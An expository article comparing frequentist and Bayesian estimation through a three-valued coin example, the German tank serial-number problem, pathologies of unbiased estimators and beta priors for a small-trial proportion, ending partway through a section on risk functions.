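# Frequentist versus Bayesian estimation: what "more correct" can mean and why the two schools disagree

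## Estimators, priors and the standards for judging them

Statistical estimation is the use of data to put a number on an unknown quantity, such as the share of voters who favour a candidate or the mass of a particle. Two schools dominate the subject. Frequentist statisticians judge a method of estimation by how well it would perform over many repeated uses. Bayesian statisticians begin with a probability distribution that describes what they know or believe about the unknown quantity before the data arrive, then use Bayes' theorem to revise it. The two schools usually give nearly the same number when there is plenty of data, but with few data they can give different numbers from the same observations and the same model. Each side can then show that its answer is better by its own standard.

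In *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, Bayarri and Berger (2003) wrote that frequentists and Bayesians had been arguing for nearly a century. They thought the philosophical dispute was far from over, but that the debate was much calmer among people choosing methods.

### The vocabulary, and a coin

The unknown quantity is the *parameter*, usually written θ (theta). A statistical model gives the probability of every possible set of data for each value θ could have. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a number, and an *estimate* is the number it gives for one set of data. The distinction matters because frequentists mostly judge the rule, while Bayesians mostly judge the estimate. Fisher (1922), the British statistician and geneticist who gave "parameter" its modern meaning, complained that writers used the same name for the true value and the estimate calculated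 from a sample. He blamed that confusion for the survival of "inverse probability", the name then used for Bayesian reasoning.

A small example is enough to define the remaining terms. An analyst tosses a coin twice, and its chance of heads must be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The model then fits in a table of nine cells, one for each combination of the chance of heads and the number of heads tossed.

| True chance of heads | No heads | One head | Two heads |
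|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The 0.32 in the top row is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, since the single head can come on either toss. Each row adds up to 1 because some result must occur. The columns don't add up to 1 and don't need to. Both schools accept all nine numbers, but they disagree about whether to read along the rows or down the columns.

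### Along a row: how a rule performs

Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.2 and the analyst estimates it from two tosses as heads divided by tosses. The estimate will be 0 with probability 0.64, 0.5 with probability 0.32 and 1 with probability 0.04. These estimates average 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2, which is the true value. *Bias* is an estimator's average over repeated samples minus the true value, and an estimator is *unbiased* if its bias is zero at every true value. Heads divided by tosses is unbiased because its average equals the true chance of heads, whatever that chance is.

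Being right on average is compatible with being wrong every time. With a true chance of 0.2, every one of the three possible estimates misses by at least 0.2. So statisticians also look at the *variance*, which measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and at the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth. For the top row the mean squared error is

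0.64 × 0.2² + 0.32 × 0.3² + 0.04 × 0.8² = 0.08.

Mean squared error equals variance plus squared bias. Here the bias is zero, so the mean squared error of 0.08 is all variance. A biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its variance is enough smaller. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Schools of thought for statistical inference* prefers mean squared error as a criterion and calls unbiasedness "superficially attractive".

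A *loss* is the penalty for missing the true value by a given amount, and squared error is one choice of loss. An estimator's *risk function* gives its average loss over repeated samples for each value of the true parameter. If the estimator is heads divided by tosses and the loss is squared error, the risk is 0.08, 0.125 and 0.08 at the three possible chances.

An analyst could work out all of these figures before tossing the coin, because none of them depends on the result. Frequentists use them to certify the rule. It is fair to ask why that should reassure anyone about one particular estimate. The British statistician David Cox, quoted in the same chapter, answered modestly that the long-run behaviour is meant to be "some assurance" that the conclusions from the data in hand are sound.

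### Down a column: what two heads imply

If the coin comes up heads twice, heads divided by tosses gives an estimate of 1, although the analyst knows that the chance is not 1. This counts against unbiasedness more than against the frequentist school. The three rows impose three equations on the three estimates, so no other rule for this table is unbiased, and requiring zero bias means accepting the impossible values 0 and 1. Vos (2026), in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem*, retells a more extreme case from the lectures of the statistician R. R. Bahadur, in which a mean can only be 1 or 2 but the best unbiased estimate has no upper limit. Bahadur called that absurd and advised restricting estimation theory to parameters that vary continuously.

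The column for two heads contains 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. With the data fixed and the parameter varying, these numbers are called the *likelihood*. They rank the three chances but are not their probabilities, since they add up to 0.93. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, which here is 0.8. It is 0.5 after one head and 0.2 after none, so this estimator always returns a value the coin could have.

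To turn the column into probabilities for the three chances, the analyst needs something that the table does not contain: a *prior*, meaning a probability for each chance before the tosses. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*. With equal priors of one third each, the posterior probabilities after two heads are 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688. Their mean is

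0.2 × 0.043 + 0.5 × 0.269 + 0.8 × 0.688 = 0.69.

A different prior gives a different answer. If the three chances have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.024, 0.075 and 0.064. The posterior probabilities are then 0.147, 0.460 and 0.393, and the posterior mean is 0.57.

The coin has only three settings, and neither the estimate of 1 nor the posterior means of 0.69 and 0.57 are among them. The posterior mean is used because, of all single numbers, it has the smallest expected squared distance from the parameter under the posterior. A Bayesian who wanted one of the three settings could report the most probable one, which is 0.8 under equal priors and 0.5 under the sceptical prior. The posterior is the full answer, and which single number best summarises it depends on the loss function.

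If the analyst drew the coin at random from a bag of ten, six with chance 0.2, three with 0.5 and one with 0.8, both schools would accept the figure of 0.57. They disagree when the prior does not describe an actual random draw like this one.

### Intervals

A single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is, so both schools also report ranges. A *confidence interval* comes from a rule that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, called the rule's *coverage*. For the coin, suppose the rule is to report 0.2 to 0.5 after no heads, 0.2 to 0.8 after one head, and 0.5 to 0.8 after two. If the true chance of heads is 0.2, the interval misses it only when both tosses come up heads, which has probability 0.04. The same holds at 0.8 by symmetry, and at 0.5 the interval never misses. The coverage is therefore at least 96 per cent for all three values.

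After two heads, the rule gives the interval from 0.5 to 0.8. Jerzy Neyman, the Polish mathematician who built the theory of confidence intervals, argued in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) that once the sample is drawn, the probability that the interval contains the true chance is either one or zero, not 0.96, because the interval either contains it or does not. The 96 per cent is how often the rule's intervals contain the true chance across samples, and this average may describe some samples badly.

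A *credible interval* is an interval that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, so it does let us say that the parameter lies inside it with that probability. The probability depends on the prior. After two heads, the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 holds 0.957 of the posterior under equal priors and 0.853 under the sceptical prior, so anyone who wants to state a probability for the interval has to defend a prior first.

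*Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of notes adapted from work by the statistician Philip Stark, explains that frequentists fix the parameter and average over the data that might have been observed, whereas Bayesians fix the observed data and average over the parameter's possible values. Mean squared error and posterior expected squared error are therefore averages of the same quantity under different distributions, as are coverage and posterior probability.

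### Averaging the risk joins the two

A frequentist can evaluate a Bayesian's rule, because the posterior mean is a rule that assigns an estimate to each possible result. Under equal priors, it gives 0.31 for no heads, 0.50 for one head and 0.69 for two heads. Its risk function is calculated from the rows in the same way as any other rule's.

| Risk (mean squared error) | Heads ÷ tosses | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean, equal priors | Posterior mean, priors 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
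|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| True chance 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| True chance 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.103 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Average, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.028 |

The posterior mean under equal priors is biased, averaging 0.38 when the true chance is 0.2. But its variance there is only 0.012, against 0.080 for the unbiased rule, heads divided by tosses. Even after adding a squared bias of 0.034, the posterior mean has the lower risk, as it does at the other two chances. Compared with maximum likelihood, its risk is far lower at 0.5 and slightly higher at the other two chances.

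Mixed results of this kind are unavoidable. Vos gives a short proof that, under very general conditions, no estimator has the lowest risk at every true value. A rule that ignores the data and always answers 0.2 has zero risk when the truth is 0.2, and one that always answers 0.8 has zero risk when the truth is 0.8. An estimator with the lowest risk everywhere would have to match both, which is impossible. Frequentists therefore have to add a further requirement, such as unbiasedness or the lowest worst-case risk (the *minimax* criterion), or settle for an *admissible* rule, meaning that no other rule does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

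Averaging the risk function over a prior is another such demand, and it connects the rows with the columns. With equal weights, the average risk of the equal-prior posterior mean is 0.037. The columns give the same figure. The posterior expected squared error is 0.028 after no heads or two heads and 0.051 after one head. Before the tosses, equal priors give one head a probability of 0.38 and the other two results a combined probability of 0.62, and 0.62 × 0.028 + 0.38 × 0.051 is also 0.037. Both calculations average the same squared error over the same combinations of coin and tosses, in a different order. An analyst who minimises the expected error in each column, as a Bayesian does, therefore also minimises the average risk, which is why each posterior mean has the lowest figure in the line that uses its own prior as weights.

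The right-hand column of the risk table also shows that a prior can make an estimator worse. The sceptical prior gives the chance 0.8 a probability of only one in ten, and when 0.8 is the truth, the resulting estimator has a risk of 0.103, which is higher than the crude ratio's. The notes adapted from Stark describe estimation as a game against Nature, who picks the parameter. In the Bayesian version, the analyst knows the distribution from which Nature picks, while in the frequentist version, the analyst knows only the list of possible values. On this account, Bayesians claim to know more than frequentists, and they gain by using that knowledge if they really have it.

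### Two readings of probability

Neyman rejected priors in most problems because he thought there was no prior distribution to know. He tied probability to the frequency of results in repeated random experiments. The average income of Londoners in 1935 and the thousandth decimal of π are fixed numbers, and Neyman held that ignorance of a constant does not make it random, so a prior for it usually has no meaning. Even where a parameter does vary, he added, its distribution is seldom available. He offered instead a guarantee about how often a rule gives the right answer. A statistician who always follows a 99 per cent rule will be right in about 99 per cent of cases, even if every case is a different problem.

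Abraham Wald generalized this outlook by treating both estimation and hypothesis testing as decisions with losses attached. According to Schneeweiss's *Abraham Wald* (2005), Wald's 1939 paper already contained loss and risk functions, Bayes and minimax solutions, and admissibility, though not always under those names. So the mathematics that frequentists use to compare rules included priors from the start, as devices for averaging.

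For Bayesians, a probability measures uncertainty, whatever its cause. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it as a person's degree of belief, shown by the odds at which they would bet. Someone whose odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Leonard Savage derived personal probabilities from axioms about consistent choice, and the statistician Dennis Lindley argued that consistency leaves a statistician no alternative to Bayesian methods. The physicist Edwin Jaynes disliked the personal element and treated probability as an extension of logic, in which two people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities. Savage saw some continuity between the personal approach and frequentist work. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, called the approach "a natural late development of the Neyman-Pearson ideas",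 referring to Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of testing together.

The Bayesian interpretation covers far more questions because it can assign a probability to a single event or a scientific hypothesis, which a strict frequentist must refuse to do. Richard von Mises, an early champion of the frequency view, accepted this limit and remarked that his theory had nothing to do with the probability of another war between Germany and Liberia. Another weakness of the frequency definition is that it relies on repetitions under "essentially identical" conditions. In classical physics, a coin tossed under truly identical conditions would land the same way every time.

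The notes adapted from Stark object that the Bayesians' betting argument assumes that every belief has a probability and that the bettor will cover unlimited bets. Their more practical objection is that two analysts can hold very different priors and both be correct, because a prior is correct if it matches what the analyst believes. A reader who shares neither prior may wonder why either posterior should matter. The statistician Lucien Le Cam gave the example of a posterior for a coin's chance of heads that is sharply peaked around one half. It could come from 200 tosses and an open mind, or from no tosses and a firm opinion, and the posterior alone does not show which. This is a strong argument for publishing the prior and the likelihood separately, but a weaker one against having a prior.

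Fisher belonged to neither school, because he rejected inverse probability but wanted more from a sample than Neyman's guarantee about conduct. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), Fisher argued from the theory of estimation that likelihood is an adequate basis for inductive reasoning without a prior. Neyman replied over the years that he did not recognise "inductive reasoning" in that sense and preferred to speak of "inductive behaviour". *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician* points out that both schools nevertheless work within Fisher's framework of parameters and likelihoods.

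### The meaning of probability and the choice of method

What probability means and which formula to use are separate questions, and the dispute is heated largely because people confuse them. Neyman distinguished them. He compared rival theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, each legitimate so long as it is free of contradiction, and he accepted Bayes' theorem where the prior describes something real. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) contrasts a government that wants one average for all the farms in a country with a clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients a year. The farm average is one fixed number, but the patients' true levels have a distribution, and knowing it would improve the estimate for each patient. The clinic's problem is like the bag of coins, except that the distribution is unknown, because the clinic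 sees only error-prone measurements. Herbert Robbins's empirical Bayes method gets around this difficulty, and Neyman called it "brilliant" and counted it as frequentist statistics. He was just as pragmatic about maximum likelihood, which he used only where its frequency properties suited the purpose.

A frequentist can use a Bayesian formula without believing the prior, provided the resulting rule performs well. Bayarri and Berger examine an interval for a success probability after 50 trials, derived from a standard Bayesian calculation with a small adjustment for samples that are all successes or all failures. Its nominal level is 95 per cent, but its actual coverage varies between 88.4 and 100 per cent depending on the true probability. Someone who demands a guarantee at every true value would have to call this an 88 per cent interval. Bayarri and Berger think that is too strict, because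 people use such a formula on a series of problems with different true values, and the coverage averaged over any neighbourhood of values stays close to 95 per cent. Their argument is persuasive as long as the problems do vary in that way, which is itself a mild assumption about the distribution of the parameter.

Bayesian estimates can also be judged by their long-run performance. If a Bayesian issued many 90 per cent credible intervals and only about 70 per cent of them contained the true value, something would be seriously wrong, even if each prior accurately recorded a belief.

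## Counting German tanks from serial numbers

In the Second World War, Allied analysts had to estimate the size of the German tank fleet from a few captured machines and papers. This size had many more possible values than the three allowed for the coin's chance of heads. German factories put serial numbers on their products to trace defects and supply the right spare parts. In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began using these numbers to estimate German production. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, described the work and checked it against the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry.

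The analysts started with tyres and then collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents. These numbers had gaps because each new model began at a fresh block of one hundred, and many of the higher numbers in a block were never used. Among Mark II tanks, 42 per cent of the sampled numbers lay in the first quarter of their block and 10 per cent in the last. The analysts used such figures to correct their totals. Gearboxes were easier to analyse because their numbers ran in one or two unbroken series.

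The first tank report concluded that Germany had built at most 14,000 tanks, when the accepted figure was about 40,000. Ruggles and Brodie also compared monthly production.

| Month | Actual output (German records) | Serial-number estimate | Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates are 39 per cent too high, 10 per cent too low and 4 per cent too low. The intelligence figures are between four and a half and eight times the actual numbers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the intelligence agencies because their figures date from August 1942, while the serial-number analysts were looking back from 1943 or later. Wikipedia's *German tank problem* (2024) gives a closer match, an estimate of 246 tanks a month against an actual 245, but those figures are not in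 the 1947 paper.

The worst errors came from bad samples. Estimates for assault guns were 71 per cent too low for 1942 and 62 per cent too low for 1943, because the field teams had neglected those vehicles. For flying bombs in June and July 1944, analysts estimated 18,000 by counting components, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept assembly to 6,000 at most. Switching between frequentist and Bayesian methods would not have fixed either mistake, because both use the same model of how the numbers reached the analysts.

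### Six answers from four tanks

The textbook version assumes that the tanks are numbered 1 to N and that the Allies are equally likely to capture any set of k tanks. The highest captured number is m. In Wikipedia's example, the four captured tanks are numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, so k is 4 and m is 60.

| Answer | Value | Standard it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood; posterior mode, flat prior | 60 | Makes the sample most probable; most probable single value |
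| Best multiple of the maximum | 72 | Least mean squared error among rules of that form (continuous version) |
| Minimum-variance unbiased | 74 | Least variance among rules with zero bias |
| Posterior median, flat prior | 75 | Least posterior expected absolute error |
| Posterior mean, prior proportional to 1/N | 79 | Least posterior expected squared error |
| Posterior mean, flat prior | 88.5 | Least posterior expected squared error |

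A fleet of N tanks contains N(N−1)(N−2)(N−3)/24 different sets of four, so the probability of capturing this set is 1 in 487,635 if N is 60 and 1 in 1,150,626 if N is 74. If N is below 60, the probability is zero. The likelihood is therefore highest at N = 60 and falls as N increases. An estimate of 60 can never be too high, and it is right only if the Allies captured the last tank in the series.

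The unbiased estimate corrects for this. The captured tanks leave 18 unseen numbers below 19, then 20, 1 and 17 in the gaps up to 60, for an average of 14 per gap. Before any tanks are captured, there is no reason to expect the gap above the highest captured number to be longer or shorter than the others. The natural guess is therefore that 14 unseen numbers lie above 60, which gives a total of 74. For k captured tanks with highest number m, the estimate is m + (m − k)/k, or m(1 + 1/k) − 1. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, reach the same formula by calculating that the maximum averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1) over repeated samples from N tanks. With four tanks captured out of 74, that average is exactly 60.

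Ruggles and Brodie describe this reasoning in their account of the Panther tank. One maker's moulds for wheel tyres had numbers up to 77, with an average gap of about 3, so the analysts estimated that the maker had about 80 moulds. They did the same for other makers, asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, and estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944. The true number was 276. The statistician Leo Goodman published the general theory in 1952.

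An analyst who wants to reduce squared error can do slightly better than 74 by accepting some bias. If the serial numbers could fall anywhere between 0 and N, the multiple of the maximum with the smallest mean squared error would be (k + 2)/(k + 1), here 1.2, which gives 72. Its mean squared error is N²/25, against N²/24 for the unbiased rule. This gain is tiny, but it is much larger for the batting averages in a later section.

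For the Bayesian estimates, which need a prior, Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, give every whole number the same weight. This prior is *improper*, meaning that its total is infinite, but the posterior adds up to 1 if, and only if, at least two tanks are observed. The posterior mode is 60, with a probability of only 5 per cent, and the median is 75. The mean, (k − 1)(m − 1)/(k − 2), is higher, at 88.5, because the posterior has a long upper tail, with about 5 per cent of its probability above 159. With only two tanks, the mean would be infinite.

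A prior proportional to 1/N spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of N, so 50 to 100 tanks gets about as much weight as 500 to 1,000. The posterior mean drops to 79. In the continuous version, the estimate that minimises expected squared percentage error under this prior is 72, the same as the frequentist's best multiple of the maximum. The 95 per cent credible interval and the 95 per cent confidence interval also match, both running from 60 to 127. Under the flat prior, the credible interval is as wide as a confidence interval based on one tank fewer.

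The flat-prior mean does badly by frequentist standards. If N is 74, its mean squared error is 525, compared with 336 for maximum likelihood, 219 for the unbiased rule and 206 for 1.2 times the maximum. The unbiased rule has a lower mean squared error than the flat-prior mean at every N. The earlier result that a posterior mean minimises average risk does not apply here, because it requires a finite average risk, and a flat prior over all whole numbers makes the average risk infinite.

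A Bayesian can reply that nobody thought a million tanks as likely as a hundred. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) uses a prior that is flat up to a stated limit and zero beyond it. With a limit of 200 the posterior mean for the four tanks is 83, and with a limit of 100 it is 73. This prior lets an officer who knows the capacity of the factories use that knowledge, which the unbiased formula does not allow. But if the officer is only guessing, choosing a limit of 100 instead of 200 lowers the estimate by ten tanks without any new evidence.

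The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Clark and colleagues note that an army that underestimates its enemy may be outnumbered, while one that overestimates may fail to attack when it should, as the Union general George McClellan did in the American Civil War. Squared error is the same for a miss of 20 tanks in either direction, but a commander may consider one worse than the other.

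### How to find the best unbiased estimator

The gap argument makes 74 plausible but doesn't prove that no other unbiased rule has a smaller variance. The proof starts with a crude rule that doubles the first captured tank's number and subtracts one. This rule is unbiased because a single number averages (N + 1)/2 over repeated samples, but it is very inaccurate. If tank 19 came first, the estimate would be 37, although the Allies hold a tank numbered 60. If N is 74, the rule's variance is 1,825.

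The next step uses *sufficiency*. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once we know it, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the parameter. Here the maximum is sufficient. If the highest of four serial numbers is 60, every set of three lower numbers is equally likely, whether the fleet has 60 tanks or 6,000, so the other three numbers add no information about N. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) applies this to a drone that searches for the source of a smell. To estimate the peak concentration, the drone stores only its strongest reading so far and the number of readings.

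Under the *Rao–Blackwell theorem*, replacing an unbiased estimator with its average given a sufficient summary keeps it unbiased and never increases its variance. For the tanks, the first one captured has a one in four chance of being number 60. Otherwise its number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 59, with an average of 30. Its average is therefore 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 30 = 37.5, and doubling this and subtracting one gives 74. Averaging the crude rule in this way produces the gap formula and reduces the variance at N = 74 from 1,825 to 219. The analyst can calculate this average without knowing N because the summary is sufficient.

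The *Lehmann–Scheffé theorem* shows that no other crude unbiased rule would have led to a better formula if the summary is also *complete*, which means that the only function of it that averages zero at every parameter value is zero itself. The maximum is complete. If N is 4, the maximum of four tanks must be 4, so a function that averages zero must be zero at 4. If N is 5, the maximum is 4 or 5, so the function must also be zero at 5, and so on upwards. Two unbiased rules based on the maximum differ by a function that averages zero at every N, so they must be the same rule. Every unbiased starting point therefore leads to m(1 + 1/k) − 1, which has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator at every N.

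### Where unbiasedness goes wrong

The value of this result depends on whether zero bias is worth requiring. One reason for doubt is that an unbiased estimator can become biased when the same quantity is expressed differently, for example as a share instead of a count. The best unbiased estimate of k/N, the share of the German fleet that the four captured tanks represent, is (k − 1)/(m − 1), which is 3/59 or 5.1 per cent. That share implies a fleet of 78.7 tanks, but the best unbiased estimate of the fleet is 74. The maximum likelihood estimates agree with each other, at 60 tanks and a share of 4/60. The posterior means of N and k/N also imply different fleet sizes, but a Bayesian can derive both from one posterior distribution.

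Some quantities have only absurd unbiased estimators. Minka (2001), in *Pathologies of Orthodox Statistics*, considers someone who counts x arrivals in one hour. The count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady average rate, here λ per hour. The task is to estimate the chance of no arrivals in the next two hours, which is exp(−2λ). An unbiased estimator f(x) must satisfy

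Σ f(x) e^(−λ) λ^x / x! = e^(−2λ) for every λ.

Multiplying both sides by e^λ leaves e^(−λ) on the right, whose power series is Σ (−1)^x λ^x / x!. Two power series that agree for every λ have the same coefficients, so f(x) must be (−1)^x. The estimated probability of two hours with no arrivals is therefore 1 after 100 arrivals and −1 after 101. This is the only rule whose estimates average to the correct value for every λ.

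The maximum likelihood estimate is exp(−2x), which is always a valid probability. When λ is 1, its mean squared error is 0.28, compared with 0.98 for the unbiased rule. After an hour with no arrivals, however, it gives a probability of 1 that the next two hours will be empty. The posterior mean with a flat prior on λ is one third in that case.

Minka's other example is the square of a mean. Given n observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, the square of their average x̄ overestimates θ² by 1/n on average, so the best unbiased estimate is x̄² − 1/n. (Minka's text accidentally omits the square on x̄.) If four observations average 0.3, the estimate is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16, even though a square cannot be negative. When θ is zero, the estimate is negative about two times in three. Replacing each negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to the truth,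 so the best unbiased estimator is inadmissible. Physicists who measure the neutrino's squared mass can also get negative estimates.

These failures come from requiring an estimator to have zero bias, though Minka attributes them to "orthodox statistics". The frequentist approach doesn't impose that requirement, and Vos treats zero bias as one option among several. A frequentist can reject (−1)^x because of its mean squared error, which is also a frequentist criterion.

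Minka anticipated the reply and called it a "shell game", in which the frequentist switches to another rule whenever one fails. Maximum likelihood, the usual replacement, can also fail. In one of Minka's examples, each observation is equally likely to come from a standard normal distribution or from a second normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. If the second distribution is centred exactly on one data point, the likelihood grows without limit as the spread shrinks towards zero, so maximising it pushes the estimated spread to zero.

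In another example, a laboratory measures many objects twice each with an instrument whose error variance σ² is unknown. Each object's true value is a nuisance parameter. Maximum likelihood estimates that value by the pair's average, which is at least as close to the two readings overall as the true value is. As the number of pairs grows, the variance estimate therefore converges to σ²/2 instead of σ². The unbiased estimator, which is twice as large, converges to σ². So does a Bayesian estimate that averages over each object's true value with a flat prior.

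These cases show that no frequentist recipe is safe to apply without checking. They support Minka's further claim, that Bayesian theory "dictates a single right answer for every well-posed problem", only if a well-posed problem is one that specifies a prior and a loss function. For the tanks, 75, 79 and 88.5 are all correctly calculated Bayesian estimates.

Unbiasedness is most useful when someone will add up or average many estimates. If an analyst estimates production from four tanks in each of 36 months, the maximum-likelihood estimates will fall short by about a fifth on average, and so will their total. The errors in the unbiased estimates tend to cancel. Even the negative estimates of a squared mean are useful, because replacing them with zero would push the average of many studies upwards. *Can we define a best estimator in simple one-dimensional cases?* (Lantz and Vernotte, 2013)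 recommends the unbiased estimator of a variance when an experimenter can repeat the measurement on many other pairs, but not for a single pair.

Lantz and Vernotte also show that disagreements like those in the tank problem are common. To estimate the variance of N normal measurements, an analyst adds up the squared deviations from their average and divides the total. The unbiased rule divides by N − 1, the rule with least mean squared error by N + 1, and the posterior mean without prior information by N − 3, provided N is at least 4. Lantz and Vernotte distrust the least-squared-error rule because squared error barely penalises an estimate far below the true variance. An estimate can be too low by at most the variance itself, but it can be too high by any amount. The same asymmetry helps explain why the tank estimate of 72 is lower than the estimate of 74.

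### Why a posterior mean is almost never unbiased

Under squared error and a proper prior (one that adds up to 1), a posterior mean can also be unbiased, and so satisfy both schools, only when it has no error. *A Note on Bayes Estimates* (Bickel and Blackwell, 1967) credits this result to an earlier theorem, extends it to other loss functions, and gives counterexamples that show its limits.

The proof for squared error takes a few lines. Let T be the posterior mean, and let E stand for an average over both the parameter, drawn from the prior, and the data. Assume that the averages of T² and θ² are finite. There are two ways to calculate the average of T × θ. If we first fix the data, then T is a constant and θ averages T, because T is the posterior mean. If we first fix θ, then T averages θ, because T is unbiased. Therefore

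E[Tθ] = E[T²] and E[Tθ] = E[θ²].

The expected squared error is then

E[(T − θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[Tθ] + E[θ²] = 0.

An average of squares can be zero only if T equals θ with probability one. So if the posterior leaves any uncertainty about θ, its mean must be biased at some values of θ.

The two requirements sound alike but conflict. Unbiasedness means that the estimates average 74 across all samples from a fleet of 74 tanks. The Bayesian property means that the true fleet sizes average 74 across all cases in which the estimate is 74. If estimates scatter around the truth, the highest ones are more likely to be too high, so a Bayesian with a proper prior lowers them.

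Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, make the connection exact. They prove that the expected squared error of a posterior mean equals the prior average of the parameter multiplied by the estimator's shortfall, meaning the true value minus the estimator's average. The coin from the previous section provides a check. With equal priors, the posterior mean averages 0.384 when the true chance is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 0.616 when it is 0.8. The shortfalls are −0.184, 0 and 0.184, and

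(−0.184 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.184 × 0.8) / 3 = 0.037,

which is the average risk in the earlier table.

The theorem need not hold for improper priors, and *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* (Consonni and Veronese, 1993) examines this in detail. In the continuous tank problem, a prior proportional to 1/N² has a posterior mean of m(1 + 1/k), which is the best unbiased estimate. The prior's total weight near zero is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution and the proof doesn't apply.

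The conflict shrinks with more data. Noorbaloochi and Meeden show that, in repeated independent sampling, a posterior mean and an average of unbiased estimates get closer as the sample grows. Höhle and Held find that the two schools' estimates are also close in a serial-number problem from an Irish bank that collapsed in 1885. Economic historians wanted to know how many customers its head office had, and the highest of 48 surviving account numbers was 1,812. The unbiased estimate is 1,849 and the flat-prior mean is 1,850. Höhle and Held then imagine a former employee who remembers about 2,000 customers. Using that memory as the prior raises the posterior mean to 1,852.

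## Estimating a proportion from sixteen trials

The bank employee's memory barely changed the estimate, but a prior can matter much more when the sample is small. For a proportion, we can measure the prior's influence in the same units as the data. Suppose 16 patients take a new drug and x of them respond. Assume that each patient responds independently with the same probability p. The raw proportion x/16 is both the maximum-likelihood estimate and the best unbiased estimate of p. If three patients respond, it is about 0.19.

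### Priors as imaginary trials

Bayesians usually choose a prior for p from the beta distributions. The Beta(a, b) density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers that the analyst picks. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a and b grow. The likelihood of x responses is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(16−x). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add up and the posterior is Beta(x + a, 16 − x + b). Its mean is

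(x + a) / (16 + a + b).

The posterior mean equals the raw proportion from a larger trial with *a* extra responses and *b* extra failures. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Way* that it is also a weighted average of the raw proportion and the prior mean. The raw proportion has weight 16/(16 + *a* + *b*), so a prior equivalent to four imaginary trials (*a* + *b* = 4) gives the data 80 per cent of the weight.

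| Rule | Imaginary responses and failures | Estimate if x = 0 | Estimate if x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | None | 0 | 0.19 |
| Jeffreys prior | ½ and ½ | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Laplace's rule | 1 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Minimax rule | 2 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Laplace's rule is the posterior mean under a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The University of British Columbia's *Reading Bayesian Inference* describes it as the raw proportion after adding one success and one failure to the sample. The number of added trials depends on how we summarise the posterior, because the most probable value under the same prior is x/16, with nothing added.

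### Risk functions that cross

To compare these rules by frequentist standards, we need their risk functions. The number of responses has variance 16p(1−p), so the estimate has variance 16p(1−p)/(16 + a + b)². On average the estimate is (16p + a)/(16 + a + b), and subtracting p from this gives a bias of (a − (a + b)p)/(16 + a + b). The mean squared error is therefore

[16p(1−p) + (a − (a + b)p)²] / (16 + a + b)².

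When a and b are both zero, the formula gives the raw proportion's risk, p(1−p)/16. When a and b are equal, the squared term becomes a² − 4a²p(1−p). If both are 2, then 4a² is 16 and the terms in p cancel, so the risk is 4/400, or 0.01, whatever the true chance is.

| True p | Raw proportion | Jeffreys | Laplace | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 | 0.0048 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0056 | 0.0055 | 0.0064 | 0.0100 |
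| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0092 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0118 | 0.0109 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0138 | 0.0123 | 0.0100 |
| Average over all p, equal weights | 0.0104 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 | 0.0100 |

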